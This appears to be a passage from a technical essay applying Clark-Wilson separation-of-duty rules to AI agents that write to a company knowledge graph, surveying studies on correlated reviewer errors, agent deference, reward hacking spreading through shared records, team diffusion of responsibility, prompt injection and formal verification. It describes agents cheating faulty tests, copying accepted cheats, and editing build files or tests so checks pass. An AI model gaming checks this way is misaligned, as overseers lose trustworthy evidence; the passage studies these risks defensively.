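People can also approve related writes together. If the company replaced fastpay with quickpay in 40 services, the security team would need to approve quickpay only once, and record-dependency could check that approval for each service. When each change needs a person's consent, such as when 40 services move to a new team, a person could approve a fixed list in one decision. The approval should include a hash of the whole list so that an agent couldn't add another service afterward.

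## Whether a second agent counts as a second party

After the 1987 workshop, Clark and Wilson added that separation-of-duty rules are about people. "It is people who commit fraud, not processes or principals", they wrote in comments that Katzke and Ruthberg published. A principal is an identity registered on a computer, and the computer can't tell whether two principals belong to one person. The only remedy Clark and Wilson saw was more separation of duty. Two people would have to register each new user, and the company would link every user to a unique identification of a real person. They conceded that this could still fail because some people obtain several passports.

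Clark and Wilson thought some kinds of separation of duty were stronger than others. In the most basic kind, two people perform the same operation. A more effective kind gives people different parts of a task and conflicting motives, which makes them less likely to conspire. For example, a storekeeper who must account for missing stock has a reason not to sign for a delivery that never came. A computer can check that the buyer and the storekeeper belong to separate groups of users, but Clark and Wilson expected a person to judge whether their motives conflict. One workshop group thought that repeating the same check was weaker than reaching the same result by different processes, though it left the question open.

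### What two agents may have in common

According to Clark and Wilson, separation of duty helps detect fraud and error. Two agents with separate accounts may still share an operator, a model or inputs, and each weakens the separation in a different way.

A shared operator matters most for preventing fraud. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a knowledge store for AI agents with an optional rule that nobody may publish a version they wrote. The server enforces the rule, so a faulty client program can't skip it. But the rule compares accounts, so two agents working for Dana would satisfy it unless the company treated both as Dana. That treatment fits the principle in *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) that a named person remains responsible for what an agent does.

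A shared model matters most for error, because a second copy is likely to miss the same mistakes as the first. Shared inputs can cause both problems. If the writer and the reviewer both rely on a web page that claims the bank accepts ten calls, the reviewer may confirm a false note, whichever models they use. TMA-NM's test for independent supporters covers the operator and the inputs, but not the model.

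Conflicting motives are hard to reproduce in agents. An employee who signs a false record risks losing a job, but an agent has nothing comparable at stake. The company could tell one agent to get libraries adopted quickly and another to look for reasons to refuse them, but the conflict would exist only in their instructions, which text on a malicious web page might cause either agent to ignore.

### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

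Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they tend to miss the same errors, the figure is higher. Let p be the share that each reviewer misses, and let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same errors. The share that both miss is:

p² + r × p(1 − p)

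When p is 0.1, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09r.

| Correlation (r) | Share of errors both miss | Errors that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

One reviewer working alone would let 100 errors through. An independent second reviewer would catch 90 of those, but a second reviewer whose misses had a correlation of 0.6 with the first's would catch only 36.

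Adding more copies of the same reviewer may not help much. A correlation of 0.6 would arise if, for instance, every copy missed the same 6.25% of errors and each independently missed 4% of the rest. Two copies would then let through 6.40% of errors and three would let through 6.26%, and adding more copies would never bring the figure below 6.25%.

To find r for its own reviewers, the company could plant known errors and count how often both reviewers miss them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured a related but different rate, which is how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions they had both answered wrongly. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had guessed at random among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on a second leaderboard, it was 42%, compared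 with 12.7% by chance.

The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they go wrong together or imply that r is 0.6. Two models could make mistakes independently and still choose the same wrong answer whenever both failed. The figure is more relevant to a store that treats two agents' agreement as confirmation of a fact, because it suggests agents often agree when both are wrong.

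Kim and colleagues found more of this agreement between models from the same company. They also found more between accurate models, even after accounting for a shared developer. Choosing the two best models from different companies may therefore provide less variety than it seems to. When they used one model to grade others, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

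### How well agents review each other's code

The arithmetic above assumes reviewers that catch 90% of errors. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found that current agents can do far worse. They gave coding agents chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 open-source projects, with each request building on the agent's earlier work. They identified wrong changes using hidden tests based on those the projects' developers had written.

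Ten models then each reviewed 2,180 changes. Half were wrong, and each wrong change had a matching correct one by the same model for the same request. Reviewers could write and run their own tests, and weren't told who had written the code. Seven of the models were lenient and accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong changes. The other three were strict and rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones. These four show the range:

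| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

GPT-6 Astra caught the most wrong changes, but only because it rejected most changes, right or wrong. Opus 5.5 was the best at telling right changes from wrong ones. Even so, if two independent reviewers each accepted 77% of wrong changes, both would accept the same wrong change 59% of the time.

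The experiment is also direct evidence against having a model review its own work. The three GPT reviewers accepted 68 to 82% of their own wrong changes, but 37 to 52% of those by other models. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong changes and 75% of the others'. Cuadron and Gupta had removed identifying details from the code's history, so the reviewers weren't simply favouring a familiar name.

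Using a different model doesn't remove all the overlap in failures, because some tasks are hard for every model. On their first attempts, all ten models failed to complete the same 16% of the 280 chains. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of chains that all ten failed would have been less than one.

These tests were difficult because the authors had submitted every wrong change as finished, so the reviewers saw only mistakes the authors had missed. But those are the mistakes a second party needs to catch. Many graph facts should be easier to check than code. An agent that compares a dependsOn triple with one line of a build file has much less to get wrong, although a program could do the same job.

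### Deference between agents

Two agents with different opinions may not keep them once they exchange messages. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, asked agents to play a senior associate at an audit firm and estimate a figure in a client's accounts, such as how much customers would fail to pay. Someone then told the agent, without evidence, that its estimate was too high or too low. The experiment included 9,050 follow-up messages, counting neutral ones for comparison, across twelve combinations of model and reasoning setting.

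An objection from the partner in charge significantly changed the average estimate in nine of the twelve. Objections from a colleague of equal rank and from a reviewer at another firm each did so in seven, although the colleague's result held in only three after a stricter statistical correction. The client's finance chief had much less influence. When the chief pushed for the client's preferred figure, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet never moved towards it. A hint about a promotion or a job made agents less likely to change their estimates, and the agents often named the hint as a threat to their independence.

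The agents were therefore fairly good at resisting people with an obvious interest in the result. But many of them deferred to disinterested colleagues, and an agent that reviews writes to the company graph would look more like one of those.

This deference could be hard to see in a log. Agents that changed an estimate usually justified the new figure by recalculating it from the case, and only a minority mentioned the objection. A later reader might see two analyses that agree and not realise that one agent had deferred to the other. Wang warns that two agents reviewing each other may converge in this way. The experiment didn't test that directly, because every challenger was a person described in a message.

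The company could reduce the risk by recording each agent's verdict before showing it the other's, and by requiring new evidence for any later change to it. Wang suggests telling agents to treat an unsupported objection as a request for evidence, but hasn't tested whether this works. Agents can at least respond to evidence. When the first message included supporting documents, the estimates moved significantly towards the client's figure in eleven of the twelve combinations.

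### Reviewers that spoil correct work

A reviewer that can change a write may also make a correct one wrong. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026), one agent chose among seven policies and a second agent reviewed the choice. The first agent had to rule out any policy that broke a limit protecting one participant, then choose the remaining policy that was best for everyone overall.

When the reviewer could replace any proposal, each of the two models tested replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. Ali then added what he calls an evidence gate, which let the reviewer replace a proposal only by showing that it broke the protected limit and that the replacement didn't. A program checked the evidence. With this rule, the reviewers made none of the correct proposals worse, and when a proposal had broken the limit, they found the best policy as often as before.

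The gate also blocked useful changes. In a second task, which involved choosing public projects, many proposals broke no rule but weren't the best available. Free override replaced these with the best choice more often than the gate did, by 51 percentage points for one model and 87.5 for the other.

In a gentler approach, Ali let reviewers choose explicitly between keeping a proposal, replacing it and referring it to someone else. One model, Qwen, kept all 48 correct proposals but also 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. The other, Mistral, replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones. Both were fairly small open models, so stronger ones might do better, but the contrast suggests that a company should test each reviewer with the exact choices it will have.

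Whether review helps also depends on how often the writers are right. Suppose 95% of proposed facts are correct and a reviewer fixes every wrong one. The reviewer would still add more errors than it removed if it made more than about 5.3% of the correct facts wrong, because correct facts outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1. This is another reason to limit MAGG's experts, which can revise a triple and then admit it. In the company graph, a reviewing agent could be allowed to block a dependency only by identifying a mismatch with the build file, and not be allowed to write a replacement.

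### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents can also influence each other without exchanging messages, by reading the same store. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which worked on programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and agents could pass it only by cheating in a way the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

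When they worked alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with each piece marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that saw a teammate's cheat in the record went on to cheat, although the record marked nearly all of those cheats as rejected. The reviewer's rejections couldn't undo the effect of showing other agents a method that passed the test. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

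Honest teammates helped more. With one cheater in a team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning about the faulty test reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the system had accepted a cheat, warnings had much less effect, and 82% of agents who read one still cheated. The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

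All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the experiments don't show how often cheating would start in ordinary work. A knowledge graph could still spread bad practice in the same way. Suppose an agent gets round the invariant by labelling billing-api as a test service, and the write gate accepts the change. Other agents that need an unapproved library may find the triple and do the same. If the gate refuses the change but leaves the proposal where agents can read it, some may still copy it. The company should keep refused proposals in a log that working agents can't search.

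A reviewer is also less independent if it reads the graph to learn how the company normally does things, because it may take earlier violations as the standard. It would avoid this by reading the written policy from a place that agents can't edit.

### When nobody checks the whole

Dividing a task can also lead each agent to assume that safety is somebody else's job. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), Claude models built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour. Some agents worked alone, while others worked in teams of nine copies of one model, with a manager that gave each of eight coders a separate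 part of the work.

The teams favoured saving money more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models didn't always have larger gaps, though. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

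Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to search the sepsis transcripts for three behaviours: testing the complete program, noticing that it would harm patients, and trying to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for these behaviours. They call the underlying problem diffusion of responsibility. The link between the behaviours and the difference in scores was weaker in the news task.

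Adding reviewers didn't consistently bring teams up to the level of single agents, whether each coder had a dedicated reviewer, coders reviewed one another or the manager reviewed everything. Neither did telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system or, in a separate test, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety requirements with one coder whose job was to make the finished system safe.

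The company should therefore name one person or agent to check that the whole graph satisfies the invariant, even if other agents already check each write. The safety lead in the experiment could change any file, which conflicts with separation of duty just as letting MAGG's experts revise triples does. A lead that could only inspect the graph and block writes would avoid the conflict, but the researchers didn't test one.

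### Ways to restore some independence

Using a different model for review seems to help somewhat. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing produced by one Claude model. Two reviews by that model, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The errors found also overlapped more between reviewers on the same model (52%) than between reviewers on different models (37 to 46%).

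The improvement may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different model. The mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, and a cheaper outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Hiding the original conversation from the reviewer made no significant difference, so a fresh session of the same model is a weak substitute for a second party.

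Separate evidence matters at least as much. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer from another model family can reduce shared errors but still has nothing to check the code against without a specification of what the code should do. This may partly explain why Vaid's reviewer did so much better than those in the BOBA experiment. Vaid's reviewer had to recognise one forbidden kind of code, whereas the BOBA reviewers had to decide whether a whole change was correct.

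A fixed check can be useful even if it gives an agent very little information. When an agent's work failed hidden tests, Cuadron and Gupta sent it one message saying only that verification had failed and let it try one repair. This raised the share of chains that agents completed from 51% to 59%. Restarting the agent without the message didn't help, so the benefit came from the outside information. The repairs also raised the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 percentage points. For two of the models, a single message naming the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds of the bare message.

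Two copies of one model can still provide separation of duties if it depends on their permissions and not their judgement. *L3M* (2026) describes an arrangement in which one agent builds a program but can't run it, and another runs the program but can't change it. The runner identifies the program by a hash of its contents, so nobody can swap it unnoticed. Shared blind spots wouldn't weaken these permissions, but they might lead the runner to run a harmful program, so the arrangement doesn't replace certification.

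For the facts about billing-api, a second agent is most useful for finding problems that a program or a person can then confirm:

| Fact | Second party to rely on | What another agent could add |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency | A fixed program that reads the build file | An explanation of why the file and the graph disagree |
| Owner | The person who assigns services to teams | Signs that the listed team no longer works on the service |
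| Library approval | A security engineer who didn't request the library | Scan results and possible objections |
| Retry note | An engineer who can ask the bank or test its system | Code, documents or other notes that contradict it |

If the reviewing agent only agrees with the retry note, the company shouldn't raise the note's level of trust. If the agent finds the bank's published limit on calls, an engineer can confirm the note from that document without relying on either agent's opinion.

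## Where the assumption of fixed procedures fails

Most writes to the company graph will rely on certified procedures rather than a reviewer. Certification assumes that a procedure stays the same after someone has inspected it. A language model can break that assumption, depending on where the company puts the model.

### Four places for a language model

| Arrangement | C2: can someone certify the procedure? | C5: does it turn every input into valid data or reject it? | E4: do certifying and running stay separate? |
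|---|---|---|---|
| **The agent calls fixed procedures**, such as record-dependency | Yes, because it is ordinary code | Yes, if the certifier has considered every kind of input | Yes, if the agent can't edit the procedure or the access list |
| **A procedure calls a model**, for example to extract facts or match names | Only the code around the model | Only for properties that the surrounding code checks | Yes, if changing the model counts as changing the procedure |
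| **The agent writes raw queries** | No, because each query is a new program | No, unless a write gate checks the result | No, because the agent runs programs it has just written |
| **The agent writes procedures or changes the schema** | Only if someone certifies each version before use | Only if that certification covers every input | Only if the agent can't put its own work into service |

An agent that writes raw queries is in effect the procedure, since it writes the program that changes the data. The company could certify the query interface and list it as a procedure, but that entry would permit anything SPARQL can express. A write gate helps because it is fixed code that treats each query as unconstrained input and accepts or refuses it. The gate stops only the errors its rules catch, and in Brown's trial they didn't catch a household filed under the wrong district.

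### Agents as unpredictable users

The best defence of applying the Clark-Wilson model to agents is that it never needed predictable users. In the workshop report that Katzke and Ruthberg edited, Parker and Neumann observed that a system can be programmed in advance and is highly predictable, while people are neither. A clerk could be careless, dishonest or fooled by a forged invoice. The rules limited the damage an uncertified clerk could do by restricting which programs the clerk could run. A coding agent that can only call record-dependency is in much the same position.

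Jiang and colleagues make this idea precise in their proofs about PerMIT, the system that protects an agent's memory by having users confirm values. They treat the model as a strategy, meaning any function that takes what the model has seen and done so far, along with random choices, and returns its next operation. The model can reach the memory only through a fixed set of operations. The theorems hold for every strategy, so they still apply if an attacker takes over the model or a new version replaces it.

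*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to tidy project notes by deleting drafts more than 30 days old and merging the rest. The agent can only propose typed actions, and a small audited program allows or blocks each one. Before a deletion, the program checks that the file exists, is more than 30 days old, belongs to the user and is inside the permitted folder. If the agent picks last week's draft, the deletion fails, whatever led the agent to choose it. But the program doesn't check whether the file is a draft, so the agent could still delete an old final version. The certifier has to notice that gap, as with any other procedure.

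### A model call inside a procedure

Some useful procedures need a judgement about language. Suppose a security bulletin warns about "the Fastpay client", and the company wants a procedure, link-bulletin, to connect the bulletin to the right library in the graph. The procedure sends the text to a model, which returns either fastpay or fastpay-core.

To satisfy C5, somebody would have to certify that, for every possible bulletin, link-bulletin either produces valid data or makes no change. Nobody can certify this if "valid" includes choosing the right library, because there is no complete specification of which wording refers to which library, and so nothing to prove the model's answers against. The model may also give different answers to the same text on different runs, as happened with SAP's security scan in 19 of 56 cases. A bulletin could also contain instructions aimed at the model.

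Testing can only put a limit on how often the model is likely to be wrong. If the model has an error rate of p, the chance that it gets n randomly chosen test cases right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a rough upper limit for p, at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a mistake, the error rate could therefore still be 0.1%. At that rate, a procedure that extracted 1,000 facts a day might get one wrong daily. SAP's developers tested their scan on 33 cases with a planted risk, and it never let one through unsafely. Even if those cases had been a random sample, the true failure rate could be as high as 9%. The formula also assumes that later inputs resemble the test cases, but an attacker would look for inputs that don't.

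The company can still certify the code around the model. *Kairos* (2026) describes a security monitor with the same problem. The monitor can't observe how data passes through an agent's model, so it recomputes labels when the agent tries to act. For example, it searches each outgoing action for known secrets, such as a private key hidden in a web address. In link-bulletin, the surrounding code could treat the model's answer as new unconstrained data and check that it names a library in the graph. That would satisfy C5 for the rule that every link must point to a real library, but the link could still point to the wrong one.

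A second model call may not add much protection. The 1987 assurance group expected most verification procedures to mirror the specification of the procedure being checked. Most specification errors are omissions, so the group doubted that the check would be independent. If the company's instructions to the first model don't mention that fastpay and fastpay-core are different libraries, its instructions to the second probably won't either.

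Storing the model's answer as a suggestion would be safer. The link would become constrained data only after a person confirmed it or a fixed program found the library's exact identifier in the bulletin.

### What a new model version changes

Clark and Wilson required people to recertify a program after each change. The model is part of the link-bulletin program, so a new model version makes link-bulletin a new procedure even if the company's own code stays the same. A change to the prompt or the model's settings has the same effect. Under C2, the database should then refuse to run link-bulletin until someone recertifies it.

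Recertification would mean rerunning the tests and examining every answer that changed. An overall score isn't enough, because a new version could score higher and still fail on some bulletins that the old one handled. A company with 12 such procedures and a new model every two months would need 72 recertifications a year, and it couldn't avoid them by keeping the old model if the provider withdrew it.

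The company also needs to know which model answered. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), users can't currently check this. A service that routes requests between models could secretly substitute a cheaper one. Anthropic is working on cryptographic proofs that would let a provider commit to one model and show that each response came from it. The company could then verify that the model it tested was the one that answered, but not that the answer was right.

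None of this applies to record-dependency when an agent merely calls it. The company may want to review the agent's access after a model update, but the procedure stays certified because its certification never depended on the caller. This is a good practical reason to keep model calls out of the procedures that change constrained data.

### Agents that write procedures or change the schema

One of the 1987 workshop groups concluded that procedures are themselves constrained data. On that view, an agent that writes a new procedure is proposing a change to constrained data, which needs to go through a controlled process like any other such change. The agent could draft the procedure and test it on a practice copy of the graph. Someone who can't run the procedure on the real graph would then certify it and put it into service.

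Schema changes need at least as much care, because they can undermine a certification without changing the certified code. Suppose an agent adds a relation called usesTemporarily to the schema and then records (billing-api, usesTemporarily, quickpay). A closed-world check would accept the triple because the schema now declares the relation, but the search for unapproved libraries would miss it. Whoever approves a schema change therefore has to identify the procedures and checks it affects and have them recertified.

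*CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a way of combining security controls for agents in which no component that handles a request may change the policy. The system checks that the request's policy matches the current one, both when it admits the request and when it completes it. An agent therefore can't loosen a rule halfway through a task and finish under the looser version.

The assurance group had already worried about systems that change too quickly for anyone to analyse. It gave the example of a company that requires one signature on cheques below $1,000 and two above, so the separation of duties depends on the data. It also pointed out that companies reorganise. Those changes are slow compared with the changes made by an agent that could write several procedures in an afternoon.

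### The case for enforcement outside the model

Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that fixed controls outside the model are necessary for security. A language model receives its instructions, the user's request and any documents it reads as one stream of text. The markers that separate these parts are also text, so an attacker can imitate them. Databases once had a similar weakness, when programs pasted users' input straight into queries. The solution was to send the command and the input separately, so that the database would not run input as part of the command.

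Bhattarai and Vu state a theorem that if a system decides what counts as an instruction only from the content of the text, an attacker could write some text that has a nonzero chance of passing as an instruction. The same applies to a second model that guards the first, if it reads the same stream. Their proof is only a sketch, and a nonzero chance could still be tiny. The theorem therefore implies that training can't guarantee protection, but Bhattarai and Vu accept that it can still reduce successful attacks.

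Their alternative starts with a finite list of action types. The model proposes an action from the list, and an ordinary program applies a fixed rule:

σ(action, parameters, context) → allow or deny

The context includes who is asking and where the information came from. If σ allows the action, another trusted program carries it out. As long as σ is correct and every action must go through it, nothing the model writes can cause an action that is off the list or that σ denies. This guarantee follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful, and E1 and E2 provide much the same one. In one example, σ denies writes to memory shared between users by default. The company graph exists for writes like these, so the company would have to permit them one by one through its access relations.

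### What narrow procedures cost

The main objection is that agents become less useful if they can take only the actions on a list. Bhattarai and Vu reply that a company can add any legitimate action to the list, and that every deployment restricts its agents somehow. But a company can add only the actions that somebody has thought of. Suppose an agent discovers that billing-api fails whenever the bank does maintenance. If no procedure records that kind of relation, the agent can only leave a note. A later query for every service that depends on the bank's maintenance schedule would miss billing-api.

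A system built from narrow procedures also needs many of them. Honeywell was developing a secure computer, LOCK, that used structures similar to Clark and Wilson's, and the assurance group heard that even very simple applications on it needed large numbers of procedures and protected data items.

It is hard to say how much usefulness a company would lose. Bhattarai and Vu suggest that a good system should wrongly block fewer than 5% of actions and reduce the share of tasks agents complete by less than 10%, but these are targets, not results. Evidence from related systems is mixed. Lyu and colleagues' agents did better with typed tools, though their software kept adding new tools. Jing's sandbox blocked some harmless tasks.

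The company could recover some of what it loses by treating notes as requests for new procedures. If agents keep leaving notes about bank maintenance, an engineer could add a suitable relation to the schema and have someone certify a procedure for it. How often this is worthwhile depends on what certification costs.

### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

Part of that cost is falling. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make formal verification much cheaper, where formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. He argued that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because a small program called a proof checker will reject any invalid proof and the model can try again.

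In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with a partner company, Theorem. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), whereas formal verification had historically taken years of expert effort.

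The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any make it crash. The researchers turned 239 of these tests into statements about every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote proofs that the program would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, and the Rocq proof checker confirmed them. C5 requires the same step from a sample of inputs to all possible inputs, so a certifier would find such proofs much stronger evidence than passed tests.

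OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Nobody could reasonably read that much, but only the proof checker has to process it. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

The proofs cover programs for RISC-V, a type of processor much less common than the x86 family. That restriction may not last, as *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof that covers the behaviour of an entire x86 program running on Linux.

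### What the proofs leave to people

A version of record-dependency that never looked up approvals would be wrong, but it could still run without crashing and pass every one of these checks. To satisfy C2, the company would have to prove a more specific property, for example that the procedure adds a dependsOn triple for a production service only if the library has an approvedFor triple.

AI can help with proofs of that kind too, if someone has written down what the program should do. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows its published standard. But record-dependency has no published standard. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. They discuss a case in which Claude Opus 5.5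 translated some of Anthropic's software into formal languages and produced 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider this a valuable way to find bugs, but say it doesn't establish whether the code is correct.

In their 1989 revision, Clark and Wilson separated two questions, whether a program meets its specification and whether the specification matches the real process. A proof can settle only the first. If a coding agent wrote the procedure, the proof and the specification, it could choose a specification that was easy to meet, so the certifier should write the specification or at least control it.

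In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) objects to the phrase "formally verified software" for similar reasons. He argues that people verify particular properties of a program and have to trust the definitions, the model of the machine and the prover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how fuzzing a version of zlib formally verified in the language Lean revealed a memory flaw in the runtime software that Lean programs rely on.

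The October proofs can't settle two of the company's problems. They assume that each program runs as a single thread, so they don't address conflicts like the one between record-dependency and withdraw-approval. They also can't be extended to show that link-bulletin always picks the right library, because nobody can fully specify the right choice.

### Valid writes with a bad joint result

Even if every procedure meets its own specification, the graph as a whole may not be valid. The 1987 assurance group had its deepest doubts about the inference from individual procedures to the whole. It thought Clark and Wilson had used "valid" in two senses. For a single procedure, the word seemed to mean that the data the procedure handled were consistent with one another, but in the conclusion of their induction it meant that all of the data were.

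The difference could easily matter in the company graph. Suppose a procedure called deploy-service marks a service as running in production, and its certifier confirms that it preserves the rule that every production service has an owner. Refunds-api has an owner but depends on quickpay, a library nobody has approved. Running deploy-service on refunds-api satisfies the ownership rule but breaks the rule about approved libraries, even though no two procedures overlapped and each did what its certifier had confirmed.

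The induction works only if each procedure preserves every rule that applies to the whole graph, not just the rule its certifier had in mind. Ten procedures and six rules give 60 combinations to check, and a seventh rule adds ten more. This is manageable for a company with typed operations. A write gate would also have caught the mistake with refunds-api.

*CONTINUITY* offers a way to check that components fit together. Each component has a contract listing what it requires from earlier steps, what it guarantees afterwards and which information it must leave unchanged. A signed receipt records each step, and a key for one role doesn't work for another. A contract for deploy-service could require proof that an earlier step had checked the service's libraries, but as with the write gate, somebody has to think of that requirement first.

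Harmful results that break no rule are a harder problem. Suppose agents propose moving services to the Payments team one at a time, and a manager approves each move because it looks sensible. After a few months, the team owns 60 services and can't respond to all their alerts. Every write was valid, and the company would probably add a limit only after noticing the problem.

False facts can accumulate in the same way. A procedure can't detect that a well-formed retry note is wrong, and later agents may build on it. In Bhattarai and Vu's example, each agent in a chain is right 94.3% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all n agents are right is 0.943ⁿ, or about 56% for ten agents. Bhattarai and Vu's own gate wouldn't prevent this, because it stops actions the policy forbids but not harmful ones it permits.

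Parker and Neumann's summary of the workshop records a doubt that the induction was sound for anything except toy systems. Someone in the audience replied that 747s fly, even though nobody has formally verified them. The answer was that the 747 had gone through very similar steps and probably wouldn't fly otherwise. The induction should work for the company's rule about approved libraries, because the rule is precise and only a few procedures affect it. The doubt is much stronger for the property people really want, that the graph describes the company's software accurately.

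### When an agent edits the evidence

An important difference between coding agents and clerks is that agents can change the things their records describe. A clerk in 1987 could type a false delivery into the accounts, but typing couldn't put goods in the warehouse. A coding agent's job is to change code, so it can change the build file that record-dependency reads.

Suppose a procedure accepts a fact only if it agrees with some piece of evidence. A false fact will usually fail this check if the agent that controls the fact doesn't also control the evidence. But an agent that controls both can choose any fact and write evidence to match, so the check shows only that the two agree.

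This could happen in several ways:

- An agent copies quickpay's source code into billing-api's own folder. The service now uses quickpay, but the build file doesn't list it. The extractor finds no dependency, and neither does a verification procedure that reads the build file, so the rule about approved libraries appears to hold.
- An agent reads the false note that the bank accepts ten calls, and raises the retry limit to ten. A later agent sees the new limit in the code and takes it as confirmation of the note.
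- An agent changes a test so that it matches a mistaken description of a function. The description then counts as supported.

The agent need not intend to deceive anyone. In the case of the retry limit, each agent has simply trusted what it found.

This argument is based on how the checks work, not on evidence of how often agents would cause such problems. The assurance group warned about a related problem, circular dependencies, in which two parts of a system are each correct only if the other is. Its example was the list of authorised users, which a procedure maintains but which also determines who may run that procedure. The group thought such circles invalidated the induction, because the reasoning never reaches a starting point. It also noted that a circle could pass outside the protected system and back in. This would happen if an agent read the graph, edited the code and then used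 the code to update the graph.

Bhattarai and Vu describe a similar loop in research, in which an agent invents a citation, searches for it, finds a similar-looking paper and treats that as verification. In experiments, agents have also sometimes satisfied a check without doing what it was meant to test. Some of Vaid's agents, for example, cheated to pass a faulty test.

When an agent replaces fastpay with quickpay for good reasons, the build file and the graph should both change, so the company can't reject every fact whose evidence an agent has changed. It should instead require that somebody other than the agent accept the change to the evidence first. The record-dependency procedure should therefore read the build file from the main version of the code, not from the agent's working copy. Under C3, the company should treat merging the build file and recording the dependency as two steps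 of one task, and make sure that no agent can do both alone.

A person who reviews the merge might still miss the copied source code, so it also helps to use evidence that is harder for the agent to change:

| What the company wants to check | Evidence a coding agent can edit | Evidence that is harder for it to change |
|---|---|---|
| Which libraries billing-api uses | The build file | A separate scan of the finished program for code from known libraries |
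| Whether a description of a function is right | Tests stored with the code | Tests that another team keeps elsewhere |
| How many calls the bank accepts | The retry limit and comments in the code | The bank's documentation or its test system |

The scan could also miss quickpay's code if an agent rewrote it thoroughly enough. But an agent is much less likely to do that by accident than to leave a library out of the build file.

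## Logging, auditing and undoing writes

Rule C4 requires an append-only log from which people can reconstruct each change. No one can change or delete existing entries, so an agent that can edit a build file still can't edit the history of its own writes.

According to the 1987 workshop report edited by Katzke and Ruthberg, participants took "reconstruct" to mean working out afterwards whether a loss had occurred, rather than restarting the system after a crash. The auditing group also wanted the log to record each run of a verification procedure.

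### What to log for an agent's write

A clerk's entry needed little more than a name, a time and the transaction. An agent's write depends on much more. When Dana's coding agent records that billing-api uses quickpay, the company might log the following:

| Item | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and settings | Did a model update cause a run of bad writes? |
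| Instructions | The system's standing instructions and Dana's request | Did Dana ask for this change? |
| Material retrieved | Copies of the web pages, files and triples the agent read | Did false or hostile text influence the agent? |
| Tool calls | Each input to record-dependency and each reply | Did the agent try other inputs first? |
| Proposed change | The dependsOn triple | What would the write have changed? |
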